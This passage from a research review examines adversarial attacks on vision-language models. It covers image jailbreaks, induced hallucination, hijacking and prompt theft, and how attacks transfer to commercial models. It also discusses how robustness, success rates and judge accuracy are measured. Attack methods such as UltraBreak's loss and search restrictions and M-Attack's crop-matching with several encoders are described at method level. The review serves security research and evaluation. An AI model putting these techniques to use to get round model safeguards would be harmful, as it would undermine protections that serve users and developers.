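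Their defence makes attention more concentrated, and it reduced the success of several jailbreaks. This does not confirm the explanation, because the defence could work in two ways, as Hu and colleagues point out. It could focus the model on the harmful request, which would trigger a refusal, or on the attacker's text, so that the model would miss the request and give a harmless answer. In the second case, the defence would succeed by worsening the supposed cause of the jailbreak.

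In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) tested the idea on images. Their attack shifts attention from the start of the prompt, where safety instructions usually appear, to the image. They then left the adversarial image unchanged and artificially increased attention to the start of the prompt. On Qwen-VL, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 26%, so they concluded that the loss of attention was necessary for the attack.

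The experiment intervenes in the right place but doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It used only 50 requests, a medium increase in attention worked less well than a small one, and the largest increase also shortened the answers. Giving more attention to the start of the prompt leaves less for the image. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues would have had to increase attention to some unrelated text by the same amount.

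In their own measurements, an ordinary attack on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded in 56.5% of cases even though the start of the prompt received 60% of the attention, up from 34% with an unaltered image. An image jailbreak can therefore succeed without drawing attention away from the start of the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, that part of the prompt also consists mainly of markers that show who is speaking, not explicit safety instructions, and some of the attention there probably goes to sinks.

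### Do jailbreaks and hallucinations share an optimisation problem?

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, make the most direct argument that two of the failures are one. They describe a jailbreak with the familiar target-text loss and hallucination with a loss on attention:

L_jailbreak = −log P(target | input)

L_hallucination = Σ [−log A(t) + λ Σ log A(j)]

The outer sum covers the tokens of the answer. A(t) is the attention weight on a chosen position t, the inner sum covers all other positions j, and λ sets how strongly the loss discourages attention to those positions.

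Their first proposition is that the two losses approach the same value as attention concentrates on position t and the target words become far more likely than the alternatives. This requires λ to approach zero. The second, that the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, requires a large λ, so the two conditions are incompatible. When λ is large, the hallucination loss falls without limit as attention to the other positions vanishes, but the jailbreak loss cannot go below zero.

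The first proposition would mean little even if its conditions held. Jin and colleagues found that both losses fell over 80 optimisation steps, but they were minimising both. A loss for recognising cats and a loss for translating French would also both fall if someone minimised each one, and that would not show that the two tasks share a mechanism.

The gradients were indeed similar, with cosine similarities and rank correlations above 0.93, but the theory does not explain why. On MiniGPT-4, the cosine similarity was already 0.934 when λ was 0.1, far from the large values that the second proposition assumes, and had barely changed when λ was 10. The proof also relies on a shared term that includes the value vectors, but these appear only in the gradient of the jailbreak loss. Any loss that depends on attention has a gradient that passes through the same attention weights, so some similarity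 is expected. The experiment did not include a harmless target sentence as a control. If that sentence's gradient were just as close to the gradient of the hallucination loss, the similarity would not be specific to jailbreaks.

These experiments are also very different from attacks with adversarial images. Jin and colleagues switched off image input, used 50 commonsense questions and optimised text with GCG. Their hallucination loss measures where the model's attention goes, not whether its answer is false.

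### The crossed repairs

If jailbreaks and hallucinations share a cause, a remedy for one should help with the other. Jin and colleagues tested two remedies for hallucination, OPERA and VCD, and two prompts that defend against jailbreaks, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield. OPERA penalises answers in which later words rely too heavily on a few earlier tokens, and VCD compares the model's predictions for the original picture with those for a distorted copy. HallusionBench contains questions that often lead models to hallucinate, and FigStep is the jailbreak that puts the request in an image as visible text.

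| Test | No remedy | OPERA | VCD | Goal Prioritization | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, correct on HallusionBench | 19.6% | 42.8% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 30.2% |
| MiniGPT-4, correct on HallusionBench | 15.2% | 41.2% | 33.2% | 30.4% | 28.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, FigStep success | 82.2% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 36.4% | 27.8% |
| MiniGPT-4, FigStep success | 74.8% | 27.4% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 23.6% |

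All four remedies helped on both tests, and VCD protected MiniGPT-4 from FigStep almost as well as AdaShield did. But the defensive prompts also include instructions that could improve answers about pictures for reasons unrelated to safety. AdaShield's prompt includes an instruction to examine the image carefully, and Goal Prioritization's includes one to write down thoughts before answering. A fair comparison would use prompts with the same instructions and no mention of harm.

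Part of the fall in FigStep's success could come from the protected models refusing more requests of every kind. Jin and colleagues report no test of how often these models refused harmless requests. Over-refusal can't explain the better scores on HallusionBench, where a refusal would not count as correct, so the two improvements may have different explanations. VCD is also weak evidence for a cause in attention, because it adjusts the probabilities of the next word and doesn't change the attention weights.

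The size of the effect may also depend on the set-up. Zou and colleagues measured a FigStep success rate of 12.5% on MiniGPT-4, compared with 74.8% here. One repair, the robust encoder FARE, reduced jailbreaks by perturbed images but made ordinary hallucination more common.

### Hallucination from the opposite shift

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) perturbed images to shift a model's attention away from them. They had noticed that a comma or full stop in a model's answer sometimes becomes a sink, which later words attend to heavily, and that the text after it matches the image less well. Their attack searches for a perturbed image that strengthens these sinks, not one that produces a particular sentence. The model then relies more on its own earlier text and less on the image.

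The effect was small. With a perturbation of 8/255, the attack raised the share of sentences containing a hallucination from 59.6% to 65.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 58.1% to 64.6% on MiniGPT-4. Random noise had no consistent effect, although at 2/255 it raised MiniGPT-4's rate by 5.2 percentage points, more than the attack's 3.3.

The attack still worked on models protected by the two hallucination remedies that Jin and colleagues tested. Images perturbed at 8/255 raised the share of hallucinated sentences from 43.7% to 59.0% on MiniGPT-4 with OPERA, and from 51.4% to 62.4% on LLaVA-1.5 with VCD. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA fails because it addresses sinks that form naturally, not those an attacker induces. A remedy can evidently reduce ordinary hallucination and visible jailbreaks but leave the model vulnerable to perturbations.

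Models can therefore produce false statements when they attend more to the image or when they attend less. If attention is the cause in both cases, the defect is not a consistent increase or a consistent decrease in attention to the image.

### Attacks that need the user's words

The theft of a user's prompt is the hardest failure to reconcile with the idea that the model ignores the text, because the decoder can't copy the user's words without attending to them or to tokens that already carry their content.

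Bai and colleagues' privacy images raise the same difficulty, because they changed only the answers to intrusive questions. One could instead hypothesize that an adversarial image controls how the model uses the rest of its input. That would cover these cases, but it would also describe nearly any successful attack, so it would no longer identify a particular defect.

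## Whether an adversarial image works on other models

If an adversarial image works on unrelated models, that suggests they share a weakness. An image that exploits something peculiar to how one model represents pictures should fail on almost all others.

Success in a transfer test is stronger evidence for a shared cause than failure is against one. Two models can be equally sensitive to small pixel changes, and for the same reason, but react to different patterns. The usual search for adversarial images also doesn't favour patterns that work on other models.

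### Jailbreak images that work on one model

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a family that combines different vision encoders with different language models, so the researchers could check whether sharing a component helps an image transfer. They searched for images that made models more likely to give useful answers to many harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

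The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. The researchers then made one image for eight models at once, and repeated this with three different groups. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

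Adversarial images partly worked on other models only when the models were nearly identical. In one test, the models started from the same encoder, language model and untrained projector, but some received extra training data. An image made for the model without the extra data raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. After two more passes, the score was about 40% with the attack and 30% without it.

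One small difference in training prevented transfer completely. Developers often train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, but they can also train both together from the start. An image made for a model trained jointly from the start had no effect on a version whose projector was first trained alone, although both started from the same weights. Attacking eight similar models at once produced nearly the maximum score on a ninth, except when the ninth was the version whose projector was first trained alone. How visual information enters the language model therefore seems to matter a great deal for transfer.

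Bailey and colleagues had similar results when they tried to make models output a fixed sentence. Images made for either LLaVA or BLIP-2 never produced the sentence on the other model. An image made for LLaVA and InstructBLIP together produced it in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. These rates count only exact matches, so they miss a small effect on BLIP-2, where the loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this loss is an average per token, the typical probability of a target token rose from 0.7% to between 2% and 5%, which is still far too low to produce the sentence.

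Bailey and colleagues conclude from the joint image that the models share weaknesses, but the image may instead contain a separate attack on each model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom, since there are vastly more possible images than short strings of text. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models together took no more steps than jailbreaking one, and why the resulting image didn't work on a ninth model unless that model was nearly identical to the ones attacked.

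### Shared data and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that an attack can transfer if it changes data that all models receive in the same form, such as the words of a prompt. An attack on a model's internal vectors should fail on other models unless the models' representations are aligned, meaning that the same direction has the same effect in each.

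Their argument starts with a model that computes a score w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a list of weights. A second model rotates every internal vector with a matrix Q and adjusts the weights to match:

φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w₂ = Qᵀw

The rotations cancel, so both models give the same score for every input, and any change to x changes both scores by the same amount. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the first model's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ.

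For example, suppose the first model represents a picture as (3, 4) and its score is the first number, 3. The second represents that picture as (4, −3), and its score is the second number with the sign reversed, also 3. Adding (1, 0) to each model's internal vector raises the first model's score to 4, but the second model's vector becomes (5, −3) and its score is still 3.

With a random rotation, the attack that works best on the first model is as likely to lower the second model's score as to raise it, so its average effect is zero. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, is about √(2 / (πH)) of the effect on the first model, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1.2%. The chance that the effect is at least a tenth as large as on the first model is less than three in a billion.

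Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were designed for, while perturbations of internal vectors rarely transferred. The exceptions came mostly from the first layer they tested, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there.

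For language models, they optimised 80 vectors and placed them before a harmful request, in place of the words an ordinary attack would add. These vectors could jailbreak the attacked model but mostly had no effect on others. The vectors did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. The internal vectors of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Some independent pairs still had a similarity as high as 0.99 on a measure that ignores rotations. Those pairs are close to the case in the mathematical argument, where two models organise information in the same way but along different directions.

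The argument is harder to apply to images. An attacker who perturbs an image changes its pixels, which every model receives in the same form. By the argument above, the perturbation should work equally well on any model that computes the same function. Gupta and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating text as the data of a vision-language model and an image as something closer to a change in the model's internal vectors. They justify this with measurements on 16 Prismatic models, where no pair they could compare had similar vectors just after the projector.

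They also optimised these vectors directly, without looking for an image that would produce them, and the resulting attacks transferred. This supports the idea that differences between projectors block transfer, since the attack works when it bypasses them. Transfer is less surprising where two models share a language model, because the vectors then enter nearly the same network. An attacker who can only submit images can't use this method.

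For comparison, Gupta and colleagues optimised text, without any image, against two Prismatic models at a time and tested it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models with the same language model as the attacked ones. Sharing a form of input therefore makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it. Text jailbreaks also transfer unevenly to commercial models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 46.67% on GPT-4.1 but at most 18.67% on GPT-5. Most older attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.

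### Changed content works on commercial models

Attacks that change what a picture appears to show, by moving its vector towards that of a target picture, transfer much better. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, M-Attack, which matches randomly cropped parts of the picture to the target using three versions of CLIP.

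Each commercial model described the adversarial picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates on 100 pictures.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |

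At 16/255, M-Attack also succeeded in 95% of cases on GPT-4.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning models were not clearly more resistant, with success rates of 94% on o1, 81% on a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 35% on a reasoning version of Claude 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because these models reason only in text and have vision components similar to those of the ordinary versions.

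A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. When Li and colleagues instead listed keywords for each target picture, GPT-4o's description matched at least half of them in 54% of cases and all of them in 13%. The model usually described something related to the target but often missed part of the scene.

A comparison of matching methods helps explain why earlier attacks transferred poorly. Matching the whole picture at once brought its vector closest to the target's in the public encoders, but gave the lowest success rate on the commercial models. The search had evidently exploited peculiarities of the public encoders. Cropping makes this harder because the perturbation has to resemble the target in many views. Using several encoders also helps, since success fell by about 40% with only one.

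Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tried to isolate the part of a perturbation that exploits peculiarities of the attacked model. They optimised perturbations on images without clear content, either noise or the average of many pictures, and then added them to real photographs. These perturbations still fooled the version of CLIP they were optimised on. They transferred fairly well to a related version but poorly to two models with a different design. A perturbation unrelated to what the picture shows can therefore be effective, but mainly on the attacked model and closely related ones.

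Later attacks work on newer commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that matches groups of patches as well as the whole picture, and varies the brightness and colour balance during the search. The tests used 1,000 pairs of pictures, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. Jia, Qin and colleagues also ran M-Attack on six of the models, using the same five public encoders as for their own attack.

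| Model | M-Attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 81.2% |

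Jia and colleagues tested the last five models in August 2026. Chance similarity between descriptions can explain almost none of these successes, because the weakest older attack in their comparison scored 0.2% or less on each of the first six models. Claude models resisted M-Attack best in 2025 but did worst against it in these tests. This doesn't show that Claude has become more vulnerable, because the two sets of tests used different thresholds and encoders. But resistance to one version of an attack evidently doesn't reliably predict how later models will do.

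The rates also depend heavily on how close the two descriptions have to be. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 17.7% of cases with a threshold of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded in 3% to 15% of cases on GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Such strict thresholds probably exclude many real successes, since two accurate descriptions of the same picture can easily differ in detail.

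The attacks also work outside the interfaces that developers use for testing. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which the ordinary web versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all described an adversarial picture of a panda as a dog.

### A jailbreak image that transfers

Two years after the failures Schaeffer and colleagues reported, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with a method called UltraBreak, described in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They made one image using only Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it with many harmful requests on other models.

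UltraBreak restricts which images the search can find. It moves, rotates and resizes the image at random during the search, and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The search has no original photograph to preserve and no perturbation budget. The resulting image contains smooth, visible patterns that look like writing, unlike the noise the search produces without these restrictions.

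The loss is also less specific. The usual loss rewards only the exact words of the target, whereas UltraBreak rewards words with a similar meaning. It computes the average word vector the model predicts at each position:

μ = Σ p(v) e(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

where p(v) is the probability of token v and e(v) is its word vector. The loss is 1 − cos(μ, e*), where e* is a weighted mixture of the vectors of the current and later target words. An answer that agrees to the request in slightly different words can therefore score almost as well as the target.

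The attack relies on both the image and a template into which Cui and colleagues put each request. The template asks for a list of steps and tells the model how to begin. The table shows how much the template contributes to the success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | No attack | Template without image | Template with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (attacked model) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
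| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the template accounts for nearly all of the success. On the other three models that Cui and colleagues did not attack directly, the image added between 28 and 62 percentage points. Some of this increase could come from including any image, since even a blank one can change how readily a model refuses. The template with an ordinary picture would have been a better control.

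Another comparison suggests that the particular image does matter. An image made without the restrictions raised the average success rate on the four other models from 25.5% to only 29.9%, while the full method raised it to 57.6%. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that jailbreak images fail to transfer because the attacker has too much freedom.

The evidence on commercial models is much weaker. Cui and colleagues tested three small ones with a selection of less harmful requests. The attack raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the attack added only five to seven successes on each. An older attack that transferred poorly to the open models did almost as well on GPT-4.1 nano, at 38%. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL were also harder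 to jailbreak than smaller ones, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models.

### Do hidden instructions transfer less than changed content?

Bailey and colleagues already drew this distinction to explain why their adversarial images did not work on other models when other researchers' images did. The successful attacks changed the data in a picture, such as which object it appeared to show, whereas theirs tried to hide instructions in it.

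A plausible reason for the difference is that every useful model has to recognise dogs, whatever encoder it uses, so a perturbation that looks like a dog to several encoders has a good chance of looking like one to another. A perturbation that makes a model begin its answer with a certain sentence has no such shared meaning. It can work through any peculiarity of the encoder, projector or decoder, which another model may lack. UltraBreak's writing-like patterns fit this account, because models from different developers all learn to read text in images. But Cui and colleagues did not test whether the models read the patterns as words, or whether the meaning of those words mattered.

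However, the comparison between the two kinds of attack is unfair. The successful content attacks used several encoders and methods designed to improve transfer, while the failed jailbreak and hijacking attempts mostly used a plain search through the whole model. UltraBreak shows that a better search can improve the transfer of jailbreaks too. The tests of success also differed. A content attack succeeds if two descriptions are somewhat similar, but Bailey and colleagues required every word of a sentence to be correct, a test few content attacks would pass.

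The results still count against the version of the shared-cause hypothesis in which the same pixel pattern triggers the same defect in every model, because jailbreak images didn't transfer easily between models with the same encoder. The models may still all have the same kind of defect, such as excessive sensitivity to small changes, but need different patterns to exploit it. Schaeffer and colleagues quickly jailbroke every model they attacked, which fits this possibility. The content attacks are better evidence that models share a specific weakness, since perturbations made with public encoders also mislead commercial models from three companies.

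Researchers could separate the effect of the goal from that of the search by giving a content attack a picture of a written instruction as its target. If commercial models reported seeing the instruction as often as they report seeing the wrong animal, the earlier failures would have more to do with the search than with a special difficulty in hiding instructions. Researchers would have to measure separately whether the models obeyed, since an agent can notice hidden text without acting on it.

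## How robustness is measured

Three groups have attacked LLaVA-1.5 with FigStep, the jailbreak that puts a harmful request into an image as visible text. Jin and colleagues report a success rate of 82.2% and Zou and colleagues 62.4%, but Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, report 15.5%. The groups used different requests and tests of success. Zou and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, whereas Jia, Liao and colleagues required the answer to be harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed.

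### Access, attempts and prompts

The attacker's access and budget can affect measured robustness as much as the model does. Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak success rate rose from 8% to 76% when they raised the limit on pixel changes from 2/255 to 4/255. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash using images optimised for 50 steps on MiniGPT-4. Such tests measure transfer, so even a very low success rate would not show that the commercial models could resist images optimised against them directly.

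The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take these numbers from a published comparison on Llama 2, an older language model. One jailbreak method scored 89% and another, GCG, scored 31%, but the first could pick the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG had only one.

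Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a version of Llama 2 a set of 160 requests without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 highly random answers to each request and counted the request as a success if any answer succeeded, which gave a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge. A baseline therefore needs as many attempts as the attack it is compared with.

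Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were barely harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke the rule it was meant to test. Compliance also depends on how a request is worded. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presented 272 harmful goals in six ways. Qwen2.5-VL-7B complied in 0.7% of cases when the prompt gave it a system role to play, and in 91.4% when the prompt was framed as a request for academic analysis.

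Small samples add uncertainty. A success rate of 50% on 100 requests has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) gives the average and spread over five runs, which shows how much results vary with the model's random choice of words but not with the choice of requests.

### What counts as a success

Exact string matching works well when the attacker needs one particular output, such as a command that software will execute. It works poorly for jailbreaks because many different answers can do the same harm, so researchers often have another model judge the responses. Wang and colleagues, who developed VMA, asked GPT-4o whether the response "tried to answer the user's request" despite restrictions.

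The invented table below shows how much the criterion can matter. It applies three tests to the same 100 answers.

| What the model does | Answers | Opens by agreeing | Tries to answer | Gives usable content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees, then refuses | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees, but stays vague | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Agrees, but gives instructions that would not work | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
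| Agrees and gives usable harmful content | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Success rate** | | **70%** | **60%** | **20%** |

The 70% figure is appropriate for studying control of the output, and the 20% figure for estimating harm. Comparing one paper's 60% with another's 20% would be a mistake.

Jia, Liao and colleagues score each answer for harmfulness, for how well it fulfils the request and for detail, and they count an attack as successful only if the answer scores at least 3 on every scale. By this standard, five white-box attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded in 15.4% to 62.9% of cases. The researchers attribute the low rates mainly to a lack of detail, which may reflect MiniGPT-4's limited ability as much as any remaining caution. The test therefore partly measures competence, so attacks could have a higher success rate on a more capable model even if it were no easier to jailbreak.

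### How often judges are wrong

A judge's precision is the share of its flagged answers that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers it flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 human-labelled text answers. The HarmBench classifier was trained for this task, and the other three judges are small general models given a short written instruction. The last column gives the success rate each judge would have reported, as implied by Gao's figures.

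| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human labels | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Larger judges such as GPT-4o may do much better, and Gao did not tune the instructions. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer also reversed 39% to 88% of the small judges' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's.

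Errors do the most damage to comparisons when they differ between models. If a judge catches a share r of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures, then on average

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%. For the first model, the judge counts 76% of the compliant answers (r) and 16% of the other answers (f) as compliant. For the second, it counts 90% and 30%.

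*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did little better than chance on models' answers to text-only attacks. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels, but only for answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, so the judges would do better on a normal mix of answers. More worryingly, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many small variations of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Each extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to wrongly count the attack as a success.

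Human grading is slow, and graders make errors. Two people who checked 80 harmful answers for Gao disagreed on five. In two of those cases, a refusal at the start of the answer had misled one of them.

A strong judge with a strict criterion can come close to human grading. Wang, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave actionable help. The resulting success rate differed by 0.3 percentage points from the rate human experts found. However, GPT-5 was also one of the 16 models under test, and attacks on it succeeded least often. Models sometimes favour their own answers, so checking the judge's accuracy on each model separately would be more reassuring than an overall figure.

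### Choosing a baseline

Subtracting the baseline from a success rate can make an attack look weaker than it is. In the hijacking test where Phi3 already met the criterion in 81.4% of cases without an attack, VMA added only 16 points, but it could not have added more than 19. If the cases that already met the criterion still did so under attack, VMA changed 87% of the remaining cases. Papers should therefore report the rates with and without the attack.

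Testing a model on the unaltered image shows what it does without an attack, and adding random noise as strong as the perturbation shows whether the search for that perturbation mattered. Removing the image shows what its presence contributes. In MMJailBench, the average success rate was 34.8% without an image, 35.5% with an image of noise, 37.0% with a blank image and 47.7% with a picture of an authorisation document. These averages over 16 models can hide larger effects on individual models, because Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image makes some models stricter and others more permissive.

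### Why the failures cannot be ranked

Wang and colleagues gave the judge a different question for each failure, so the failures with VMA's highest success rates aren't necessarily the easiest to cause, even though all the rates come from the same four models and the same budgets.

| Failure | What GPT-4o had to decide | Rate with unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (AdvBench) | Did the model try to answer despite restrictions? | 0.6% to 42.8% |
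| Hijacking | Did the answer fail to match the user's task? | 24.1% to 81.4% |
| Hallucination | Was the yes-or-no answer wrong? | 0.3% to 6.7% |
| Privacy leakage | Did the text contain private information? | 0% |
| Forced refusal | Did the model explicitly refuse? | 0% to 0.6% |

The targets also differed in length. The hallucination test needed only a "No", while a jailbreak needs an opening that leads the model to continue. In the privacy test, the attacker had supplied the private information. The samples differed too, because for the privacy test Wang and colleagues chose pictures that caused no leaks without an attack.

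Loose definitions can make different failures seem to share a cause. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, call jailbreaking a "structural hallucination" because they group incorrect and inappropriate outputs together. But a model that accurately explains how to do something forbidden has been jailbroken without hallucinating.

### The main benchmarks

Most benchmarks cover one type of failure, and many contain no images optimised against a model. Researchers who need such images, as in the work on VMA, take a benchmark's questions and add their own perturbations to the images.

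| Benchmark | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests in 13 scenarios, with related pictures or drawn text | Hidden perturbations |
| JailBreakV-28K | 16 risk categories and five kinds of jailbreak | Hidden perturbations and defences |
| POPE | Yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture | Adversarial images, and errors about colour, number or position |
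| HallusionBench | Harder questions, many about illusions and edited figures | Images optimised against a model |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | 50 risk categories, 13 attacks and 15 defences | Failures other than jailbreaks |
| MMJailBench | 272 harmful goals, with controlled changes to wording and picture | Hidden perturbations, and failures other than jailbreaks |

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present in the picture, so a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of about 67. An F1 score in the seventies is therefore not far above that of a model that ignores the picture.

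The two newest benchmarks show large differences between models. In MMJailBench, attacks succeeded an average of 2.2% of the time against GPT-5, 9.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.5% against Gemini 3 Flash and 78.4% against GLM-4.6V. Instructions drawn in an image succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for typed ones, and misread text explains only a small part of the gap. Zou and colleagues had found that drawn instructions succeeded more often than typed ones on older models.

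GPT-5 looks weaker in OmniSafeBench-MM. FigStep succeeded against it in 4.2% of cases, but MML, which disguises the request and has the model decode it, succeeded in 15.3%. MML succeeded in 50.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. A model's average attack success rate can be low even when one attack works much better than the rest.

Some frameworks are broader. Jiang and colleagues describe B-AVIBench (2024), which combines black-box attacks on images and text with tests for biased content. Its attacks are black-box, so the results do not show how a model would perform in the worst case.

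### What developers report

Developers' published scores often measure resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model processes. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result to that point on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. An overall score of this kind is evidence of how well a model resists hijacking, but it does not show how well the model resists perturbed images, since planted instructions can also arrive as ordinary text.

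The set-up around the model also affects the result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its behaviour. A rate measured without those instructions could overstate the risk to people who use the website.

Outside researchers have tested perturbed images directly on commercial models, as Jia, Qin and colleagues did in August 2026. Their tests predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Changing how a model describes an image also does not show that the same model would obey a hidden instruction or comply with a harmful request.

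### Measuring a shared cause

To test for a shared cause, researchers would need the same models, images, budgets and judges for every failure. VMA's experiments kept the models and budgets the same but changed the images and the judge's question. Many of the success rates at 4/255 were also above 95%, which makes it hard to tell whether a model or image that resists one failure also resists the others.

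The smallest budget that causes a failure would be a more informative measure. Researchers could find it for every combination of model, picture and failure, using the same search, the same number of steps and targets of similar length. If the failures share a weakness, pictures that need a small budget for a jailbreak should also need a small one for a false description or a leak. The experiment should include a harmless target sentence. If it followed the same pattern, the shared weakness would lie in how easily images control the output in general, not in anything specific to safety or accuracy.

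No single question to a judge works for every kind of failure, but exact matching could show whether the target text appeared. A second judge could assess whether the answer did what the attacker wanted, if researchers had checked that judge against human labels for each kind of failure and each model.

Four models are too few for such a comparison. Even if two failures had nothing in common, the same model would be most resistant to both about one time in four. A larger sample could still mislead if some developers train their models more carefully in every respect, so it should include models that differ in only one component, such as the encoder or the safety training.

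## Defences and which failures they cover

A defence can stop every adversarial image in a test and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Many tests reuse attacks made for an undefended model, whereas an adaptive attack takes the defence into account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

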